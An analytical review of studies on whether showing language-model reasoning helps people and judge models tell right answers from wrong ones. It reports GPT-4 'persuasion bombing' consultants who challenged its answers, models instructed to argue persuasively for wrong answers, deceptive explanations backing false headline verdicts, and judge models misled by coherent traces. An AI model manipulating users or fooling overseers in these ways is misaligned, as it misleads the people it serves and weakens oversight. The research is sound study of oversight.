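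A participant who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored 5, so the lower score in the full-trace group may mean that its members copied more. In written comments, 35.3% of that group described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. But rejecting correct answers would also have lowered their scores, and total scores can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, so the study gives no value for c or w.

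Fernandes and colleagues measured how well participants' confidence separated their own right answers from their wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer by the same person are picked at random, the chance that the person was more confident in the right one was 59% with answers only, 59% with summaries and 56% with full traces. Guessing would give 50%. The differences between groups could be due to chance, so these results don't show that reading the reasoning helped people notice when they had gone wrong.

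### The formats people prefer

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format. The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six, then put a single mistake into some of the solutions. They asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find the faulty step, if there was one. A false alarm in the table is a report of a mistake in a correct solution.

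| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Mistakes located | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
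| Several attempts with a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |

The format with the most votes, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding mistakes, and plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. Headings and stages may make a solution look well organised without making individual steps easier to check.

The mismatch between what participants preferred and what helped them find mistakes is less striking than it first looks. The winning format beat plain reasoning by only 13 votes to 11, and with 50 participants, the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% probably mean about two and five mistaken reports. Breaking a problem into smaller ones was also popular and did nearly as well as plain reasoning at locating mistakes. Participants said they would rely most on plain reasoning, which was the easiest format to check, so their trust was better placed than their preferences.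 The strongest part of the result is the gap in located mistakes, between 57.1% and 95.5%.

Lim and colleagues tested whether people could find a planted mistake, not whether they accepted a wrong answer. These are different tasks, and people usually look for mistakes only when someone asks them to.

### When the reasoning is flawed but the answer is right

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the answer. They gave 68 people six simple factual questions, each with an answer and a step-by-step rationale. Half the rationales contained a planted flaw. For example, one question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer given was "no", which is correct, but the flawed rationale began by placing Miami in California.

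Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. Adding a sentence that expressed certainty raised acceptance from 91% to 96%, while adding one that expressed doubt lowered it to 84%. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request.

The answers in these examples were right even when the rationales were wrong, so the figures describe acceptance of correct answers (c). Bad reasoning and expressions of doubt each made people reject some correct answers. Most adults know where Miami is and have good grounds to accept that answer whatever the rationale, so the 86% doesn't prove that people ignore bad reasoning. Every participant saw rationales, so Sun and colleagues could not compare the effect of showing one with showing none.

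A larger study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also included wrong conclusions. About 800 people each evaluated one moral judgement, such as whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was acceptable. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the label in a published dataset, which reflects majority opinion. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the reasoning, then left some of it unaltered and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest.

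| Judgement | Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Incorrect | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
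| Incorrect | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

Readers judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning had no planted flaws, 4% of readers reported an error if the judgement was correct and 27% if it was incorrect. They also found planted flaws more often when they had reason to dislike the result. Across all participants, trust correlated with agreement with the judgement at 0.82. Some of this correlation comes from combining correct and incorrect judgements, but it was still 0.72 and 0.64 within the two groups.

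The reasoning did little to persuade people to accept moral judgements that most people reject. Agreement stayed between 2.07 and 2.81 on a seven-point scale, even with clean reasoning. The participants had moral opinions of their own, unlike Palod and colleagues' participants, who usually could not tell whether an integral was right.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". When the judgement was incorrect, 62.3% of readers reported an error in the neutral version and 52.0% in the confident version. Agreement was similar, at 2.52 with the neutral tone and 2.46 with the confident one, and trust barely changed. Confident wording made people less likely to notice flaws but no more likely to believe the conclusion. The paper's closing claim that confidence inflates reliance goes beyond these results. Sun and colleagues did find an effect on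 acceptance, perhaps because they stated the model's certainty in a separate sentence and asked about facts instead of morals.

Omissions were the hardest flaw to find, and they were also common in practice. Park and colleagues found them in 36–42% of cases in a sample of reasoning from older commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these may have been steps too obvious to mention, which the researchers acknowledge could also be true of the omissions they planted.

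### Explanations written for a false claim

The best evidence that an explanation can increase belief in something false comes from *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 11,780 ratings of news headlines by 589 people. Participants rated how true each headline seemed from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some received only a verdict ("This is false"), while others also received a reason.

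The researchers had GPT-3 write the reasons by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". For deceptive feedback, they gave it the wrong phrase, so its explanation supported a false verdict. They then selected explanations that were relevant to the headline and not repetitive.

A false verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased those effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case. The effects were not measurably smaller for participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking.

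Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain this, as they do for the spread of false news. A simpler explanation is that people often start out roughly right, which leaves honest feedback little room to change their ratings and deceptive feedback much more.

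Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, in that the reason seemed to support the verdict but did not. An example would be "The headline is false because the mayor is unpopular", since the mayor's popularity has no bearing on whether the event happened. These explanations were less persuasive than logically valid ones, so readers evidently paid some attention to the argument and weren't just reassured by being given a reason. But a valid argument can start from a false claim, and readers who don't know the claim is false have no reason to object.

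GPT-3, which predates reasoning models, wrote these explanations to justify verdicts the researchers had already chosen. They resemble the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment more than a raw reasoning trace, which can include doubts about the answer.

### When users challenge the answer

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, examined what happened when management consultants solving a business problem with GPT-4 asked it to justify its answers. According to Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, the model often responded to challenges by arguing further for its original position. It claimed more authority, added steps and variables, or acknowledged the consultant's concern before returning to the same conclusion. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

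Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Ferrazzi and Smith mention 72 consultants, while Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244. The smaller number may refer to the consultants whose challenges the researchers analysed. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 challenges and reports that all of them led to escalation.

The study classified GPT-4's replies, which gives useful evidence about how a model can respond to doubt but does not show how often consultants changed their minds or whether they should have. Downes, a critic of the study, questions whether the business task had a correct answer. Without one, the model's answers can't be sorted into right and wrong, and c and w can't be calculated. It is also hard to tell whether the model was escalating or just complying, because a user who asks a model to defend a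 recommendation has asked for more argument.

According to MIT Sloan, Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the working paper, attributes the behaviour to a design aimed at "adoption and stickiness", but transcripts of conversations cannot establish why a model behaves as it does. Other research, which Ferrazzi and Smith also cite, found that AI assistants tend to favour the user's view, which suggests they would give way under pressure. Whether an assistant gives way probably depends on the model and on how the user phrases the challenge. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its replies are weak evidence about current models.

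### The effect on c, w and discrimination

Only Palod and colleagues measured all three quantities with and without the reasoning. In their experiment, traces raised acceptance of correct answers (c), left acceptance of wrong answers (w) about level, and probably improved discrimination between the two. The evidence that w rises is much stronger for explanations a model writes to defend a fixed answer, mainly because of the headline experiment. Visible flaws in the reasoning made people less willing to accept correct conclusions. People also reported more trust after reading reasoning that had not improved their work, but reported trust is a poor substitute for w because someone can trust a system more and still reject the same wrong answers.

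A designer could reasonably conclude that an unedited trace is safer to show than a polished defence of the answer, but the evidence is too limited to say how much safer. It also doesn't show whether a longer trace has a different effect from a short one. Chen, Gao and Liang tested this by comparing brief with extensive reasoning.

The participants were mostly online workers and students, and few had professional knowledge of what they were judging. Palod and colleagues also paid theirs 25 cents for each right judgement and showed them wrong answers half the time. This gave them more reason to be suspicious than someone who asks a chatbot a question between other tasks and has usually found it reliable. Such a user may accept far more than 54% of wrong answers, with or without a trace.

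The most important gap is that none of these experiments showed people a reasoning trace for a question about an obscure fact, although Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning led several models to give more wrong answers to such questions. A reader with some schooling can check the steps in a trace for a physics problem. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's summary about the $2 million bond contained no faulty step to find, so a reader would have had to look up the figure.

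## Is it the length of the reasoning that persuades?

Psychologists tested whether longer messages are more persuasive decades before reasoning models existed. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that readers with little stake in an issue agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. For readers with a real stake, the effect of extra arguments depended on how good the arguments were. Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that people examine arguments when they are both motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on easy cues such as the number of arguments.

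The theory predicts that a long trace will sway users who can't check a model's answer, however motivated they are to do so.

### Length and what the reader knows

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) tested a similar prediction with 120 psychology students. The students first listed what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. One or two weeks later, they read an interview in which a graduate student made three arguments against preservation. The arguments averaged about 160 words in the long versions and about 80 in the short ones, with essentially the same information. The versions also differed in argument quality. Strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and weak ones relied on sources such as a friend's father.

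The table shows students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, with higher numbers closer to the interviewee's view. The figures are simple averages of the published group means.

| Beliefs and actions listed | Long arguments | Short arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

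Length made a difference of 1.5 points for the students who had listed least and almost none for those who had listed most. The students who had listed most responded to the quality of the arguments instead. But with only about 40 students in each row, the effect of length did not differ between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

Longer arguments also made the interviewee seem more expert, but the arguments themselves did not seem more valid. A user who can't follow a trace may similarly take its length as a sign that the model worked carefully.

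A longer message doesn't always increase belief, and an increase isn't necessarily a mistake. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments persuaded people more than two only if they expected to discuss the topic later. Engaged readers can reasonably be more convinced by the longer message, because the extra arguments may add substance. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 experiment, compared nine arguments with three and found no significant overall effect.

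### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people believed a model's answers and how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave 179 people 40 questions each, on academic subjects or trivia, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. Some answers were given without explanation in a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Others came with a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). At each length, the model expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

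Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The evidence for both differences was strong, with a Bayes factor of over 100 for the first and 25 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

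Longer explanations persuaded participants without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no reason given, both barely better than guessing. The data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference between the two conditions than if there was one.

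The models' internal probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones 75–78% of the time, but their explanations failed to convey this information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Length added by a fixed instruction doesn't help readers judge a particular answer the way "I am not sure" can.

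These were post-hoc explanations, since the researchers selected each answer before asking the model to explain it. The participants also knew little about the academic subjects. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, length had the most influence on readers with little knowledge.

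### One reason or three in a hiring task

Chen and colleagues obtained a different result. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide whether to hire each of 40 candidates. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education) determined the correct decisions. Participants and the AI system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had ten past hiring decisions to learn from.

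For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same information Gemini had. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that Gemini did not have this score. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that Gemini would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule Gemini more often in the second half.

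For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw Gemini's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, and received no feedback between candidates. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs, each with a separate reason for the same recommendation. In the paper's example, the one-paragraph version has about 60 words and the three-paragraph version about 180.

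| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to second half | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In the second half, brief reasoning raised agreement by four percentage points, and making it three times as long added another 0.4 points. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +2 points for that extra effect. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made 20 decisions in each half. Length may have had a small effect, but it was probably smaller than the effect of showing any reasoning.

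The paper's example shows why participants should have been wary. Gemini advised against hiring someone who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience, because the company had rejected a candidate with the same experience score and a 4 for education. But the company had also hired someone with a 4 for education and less experience. Personality fit, a score Gemini did not have, could explain both decisions. The extensive version mentions both cases without pointing out that they conflict.

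The private information improved accuracy in every group, but by two to three points less in the groups that saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants too trusting, so they relied less on what they knew. The smaller gains probably exaggerate the harm, because the researchers also report that reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when Gemini was more accurate than the participants. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started higher, and would have gained less even if they had finished at the same accuracy as the others.

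The published agreement rates also combine correct and wrong recommendations, so they do not give c and w (the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers). Gemini was the weaker judge in the second half, so some of the extra agreement there was probably with wrong recommendations.

### Where the effect of length may level off

The word counts could reconcile the two experiments. Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words, while the brief reasoning in the hiring example has about 60, so the hiring experiment's range of lengths began roughly where the other's ended. Steyvers and colleagues also found stronger evidence for an effect of adding a short reason than for an effect of lengthening it. Both results would fit an effect that rises quickly over the first few dozen words and then levels off.

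The two experiments also measured different things. Someone can become more confident in a recommendation, say from 70% to 80%, without changing a yes-or-no decision. Agreement also includes cases where the participant and Gemini had already reached the same decision, and more reasoning could hardly increase agreement in those cases.

Length may also matter more when people can compare explanations of different lengths. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, each person saw explanations of different lengths, so a short one could seem inadequate next to the others. Each hiring manager saw only one length and could not make that comparison.

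Differences in knowledge are a less convincing explanation. The hiring managers had past cases to learn from and made their own decision first, which might have made length less persuasive to them. But length also added little to agreement in the first half, when they had no private information and Gemini was the better judge, though agreement was already around 90%, which left limited room for an increase.

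Comparing different kinds of explanation can't show whether length itself persuades. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the kinds people spent longer reading also changed more minds, but those kinds differed in content as well as length. The full traces and summaries that Palod and colleagues compared also differed in both.

Even the extensive hiring rationale was far shorter than most raw traces, and it contained only reasons for the recommendation. A trace of several thousand words might impress readers more, bore them, or reveal the model's uncertainty. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answers with 60, 600 or 6,000 words of the model's reasoning and recording their confidence and decisions.

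### Meaningless text in place of a trace

A stricter test of length replaces the reasoning with text that has no meaning. People would notice this immediately, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, could try it because their readers were language models. (This is a different team from Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who measured factual accuracy.)

The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without built-in reasoning, had answered correctly. Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Tencent, then argued for a wrong answer. It was told to assume the answer was true, explain why it made sense and try to persuade others. Qwen2.5-7B read the argument and answered again with a single letter. The researchers varied the text that accompanied the argument. When that text was padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, they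 matched its length to Hunyuan-7B's own reasoning trace, which averaged 362 tokens.

| Sent with the argument | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan-7B's trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace for the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding had about four-fifths of the effect of the real trace, and longer padding had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer 47.0% of the time with 20 tokens of padding, hardly more than with none, and 67.8% of the time with 1,000 tokens.

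Stating the conclusion also had an effect. Repeating it for 20 tokens had the same effect as padding as long as the whole trace. When Zhao, Li and colleagues stated the conclusion once, surrounded by padding that brought the total to 362 tokens, the rate rose to about 73%. Stating it ten times made little further difference. A plain statement of the conclusion within padding therefore persuaded this model more than several hundred tokens of reasoning.

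Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace had the opposite effect, making Qwen2.5-7B less likely to switch than it was with no trace. The researchers attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The trace may instead have informed Qwen2.5-7B, if it sometimes gave the right answer or included doubts about the wrong one. Either way, length alone does not explain the result.

The substitution results come from only one pair of small models, and padding is so unlike ordinary text that it may have disrupted the reader rather than persuaded it. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. Reversing these positions in a further test changed the persuasion rates, but the pattern across models remained. The most important limit is that Hunyuan-7B always argued for a wrong answer, so the results show a rise in w but don't measure c or discrimination.

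### Thinking without showing the trace

Zhao, Li and colleagues also separated the effect of thinking from the effect of displaying the thought. They had seven models persuade one another, three of which could argue with their thinking switched on or off. When the reader saw only the finished argument, switching on thinking changed the average persuasion rate as follows:

| Persuader | Effect of thinking, trace hidden |
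|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −8.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-7B | +1.7 points |

Sending the trace with the argument raised the persuasion rate by 21 points on average. The researchers had assigned the wrong answer in advance, so thinking could affect only how a model argued for it. Thinking made the argument less persuasive in two of the three models. The researchers suggest this may be because the models included points that conflicted with their own case.

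Thinking longer and showing the reasoning are therefore separate causes, and they can have opposite effects. The 21-point increase is not evidence that thinking makes replies more persuasive in commercial products that hide the raw trace. These experiments also switched thinking on and off, so they do not show what happens when a model that already thinks does so for longer.

Reader models that could reason before answering also adopted the wrong answer less often. The difference was 3.4 points when the persuader's trace was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. Asking readers to look for unsupported or merely rhetorical claims helped too, but Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that this can make a model reject valid corrections.

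### Rebuttals with more and less reasoning

An experiment can show whether fuller reasoning helps a model tell good corrections from bad ones only if it includes both. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight chat models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on both kinds. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then presented one model with the other's answer as a challenge from a user. The challenged model was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

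The challenge contained the other model's full reasoning, about half of its sentences, or only the answer. Other versions imitated casual remarks from a user. The table gives averages over the eight models, with d′ (discrimination) calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Challenge | Correct challenges accepted (c) | Wrong challenges accepted (w) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 |
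| Half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 0.45 |
| Full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 |
| A brief specific objection | 58.8% | 38.1% | 0.53 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.56 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 |

Fuller reasoning persuaded every model more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the models saw the full reasoning instead of the answer alone, c and w each rose by about 30 points, while d′ hardly changed. This matches the hypothesis much more closely than Palod and colleagues' result for human readers, who did not accept wrong answers more often when they saw a trace.

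The experiment doesn't isolate length, because cutting half the sentences also removes half the argument. The quality of the argument also mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original when a model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

The casual remarks show that a challenge can persuade without any reasoning. "The answer should be C" was the most effective challenge, perhaps because the models treated it as an instruction, whereas the formal challenges required them to assess the reasoning and then choose. Kim and Khashabi describe its effect as indiscriminate because the gap between c and w was only 17 points, compared with 21 for full reasoning. On the d′ scale, however, the models discriminated better after this remark than after any other challenge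 in the table, though they still accepted three-quarters of the wrong corrections.

At the average acceptance rates for full reasoning, a model that was originally right in half of the disagreements would become more accurate, because it would accept more good corrections than bad ones. If it was originally right in more than about 60% of them, the same rates would make it less accurate.

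## Does seeing the reasoning help those whose job is to check answers?

Overseers, the people or models that check another model's output, might get more out of a reasoning trace than ordinary users do because they read it to find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this with ten judge models in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, and the effect depended on the judge. Seeing a trace written by a small model led weak judges to accept many more wrong answers, while the strongest judge accepted far fewer answers, both right and wrong.

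### The same answers with and without the trace

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (combining facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). The judges marked each answer once without its reasoning trace and once with it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of their own.

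On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The published table gives each judge's "overconfidence", the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and its "conservativeness", the share of all answers that were correct but rejected. Dividing each figure by the share of wrong or correct answers gives the acceptance rates w and c. For Qwen3-8B, judging its own model's answers without the trace:

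w = 38.2 / 76.8 ≈ 50%

c = 1 − 3.6 / 23.2 ≈ 84%

The next table gives the results of this calculation for six of the judges, along with their discrimination (d′). The arrows show the change from seeing the answer alone to seeing it with its trace.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | d′ | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | 58.2% → 33.2% |
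| Llama 70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 1.35 → 0.89 | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 1.54 → 0.87 | 79.4% → 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Qwen3-8B became more lenient and also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, raising its threshold for acceptance by about one standard deviation, but its discrimination did not improve either. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as using the reasoning as evidence. Those judges caught errors they had missed before, but on these figures they also rejected more correct answers.

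Only 116 of the 500 answers were correct, so the fall in d′ for any single judge could be due to chance. But d′ fell for all ten judges, including the four not shown here. The judges all read the same traces, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments, though it still makes a general improvement unlikely.

The size of the effect on weak judges is less certain. Tu and colleagues also report a separate run on Natural Questions in which Qwen3-8B again judged its own answers. The trace raised w only from 42% to 49%, and d′ rose slightly, from about 0.8 to 1.0. The model had answered 36.6% of the questions correctly in that run, so the questions or settings must have differed, but Tu and colleagues do not explain the gap. In the same run, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it marked them immediately after writing them and 61.7% when it marked them as a separate judge with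 the trace, so context showing that it had written the answers made almost no difference.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B is asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. Its trace places the song on the wrong album, "recalls" a fan named Amanda Kessel and gives her name instead of the correct answer, Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues think such traces mislead weak judges because everything after the first mistake fits together. Another trace, on when Toyota first came to the United States, mentions the correct year, 1957, but then dismisses it in favour of 1958. A judge that knows the history could use that passage, but one that doesn't may be misled by the claim that 1958 is "the commonly accepted answer".

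### When agreement with the truth is misleading

With the trace, Claude's agreement with the truth rose by eight percentage points, even though it got no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It rejected 81 more wrong answers and 40 more correct ones, which raised its agreement mainly because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than Claude scored without the trace. If half of the answers had been correct, then at the same acceptance rates, seeing the trace would have lowered Claude's agreement from 81% to 74%.

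With A again standing for the share of answers that are correct:

change in agreement = A × (change in c) − (1 − A) × (change in w)

With Claude's rates, seeing the trace increases agreement only if more than about 62% of the answers are wrong. With Qwen3-8B's rates, it increases agreement only if more than about 76% of the answers are correct.

GSM8K meets the second condition, since 94% of the answers there were correct. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces, but only because it accepted nearly every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. To remove this distortion, the researchers built a balanced set from MATH500 with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers. The traces lowered agreement for five of the six judges tested on it. Qwen3-8B accepted all 70 correct answers and 59 of the 70 wrong ones.

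Accuracy can mislead anyone evaluating an overseer. As models improve, most of their answers are correct, so a checker that approves almost everything will look accurate while missing most of the errors.

A stricter judge can still be useful. Among the answers Claude accepted, the share that were wrong fell from 51% to 31%, which could matter a great deal if someone acts on every accepted answer. But an overseer can also ask for strictness directly. If Claude had kept its original d′ and raised its threshold until it accepted only 56% of correct answers, then under the bell-curve model it would have accepted about 4% of wrong answers instead of 8%.

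Claude may have rejected correct answers because a small model's trace often contains false statements before a correct answer. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on final answers, so a correct answer can follow flawed reasoning. The instructions may also have contributed, because they let the judge approve an answer only when "sure", and a trace full of phrases such as "I need to make sure" could discourage approval.

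### Traces from a stronger model

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, even the strong judges accepted far more wrong answers if they saw the trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right. The six judges in this test accepted between 12% and 34% of its wrong answers without the trace, and between 63% and 98% with it.

Claude was the most resistant of the six, yet after reading DeepSeek-V3.1's traces it accepted about 63% of wrong answers, up from about 12%, and 78% of correct ones, down from 92%. Its d′ dropped from about 2.6 to 0.4, and its agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. A change of threshold can't explain this, though it could explain Claude's response to Qwen3-8B's traces. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own wrong answers after reading its own traces, it accepted 94% of them.

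Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Without the traces, judges accepted fewer of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's, so the answers themselves were not unusually convincing. But the generator's strength may not fully explain the traces' effect. GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers changed by −2 points with traces from Qwen3-8B, +7 with Qwen3-14B's, +6 with Qwen3-32B's and +70 with DeepSeek's. The much larger increase with DeepSeek's traces suggests that they also differed in some other way, perhaps in how they presented the answer. Comparing several strong generators on the same questions would help settle this.

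### Irrelevant facts and false ones

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They then made the statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct.

| Judge | Answers accepted with the original trace | With four true, irrelevant statements at the start | With four false ones at the start |
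|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Inserting true statements about the Earth's orbit, which are irrelevant to who appeared in a music video, sharply reduced acceptance for every judge here except Llama 8B. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 97% of the correct answers after reading these statements. Tu and colleagues conclude that judges treat fluency as a sign of correctness, but "coherence" may be the better word, since each inserted sentence was fluent on its own.

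False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them did not always reduce it. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers when three of the four statements were false and 23.4% when all four were. The effect also depended on where the statements appeared in the trace. The true statements lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate to 61.0% when placed at the start but only to 86.0% when placed at the end.

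These figures combine correct and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the disruption made the judges better or worse at telling them apart. They show that a judge's verdict depends partly on how coherent the trace is. In the earlier padding experiments, meaningless text made a small reader model more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Readers in those experiments had to choose an answer themselves, and the padding accompanied an argument instead of interrupting one.

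### People who research a model's answer

Unlike the judge models, human overseers may be able to look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this helps with scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker models can check more capable models.

They recruited 106 freelancers and gave each one 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each, read an answer written by GPT-4 and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75%. Half of the participants also received six research questions that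 GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

People's final answers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, and neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. On average, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less in those cases, so the research did carry some information about whether the answer was right.

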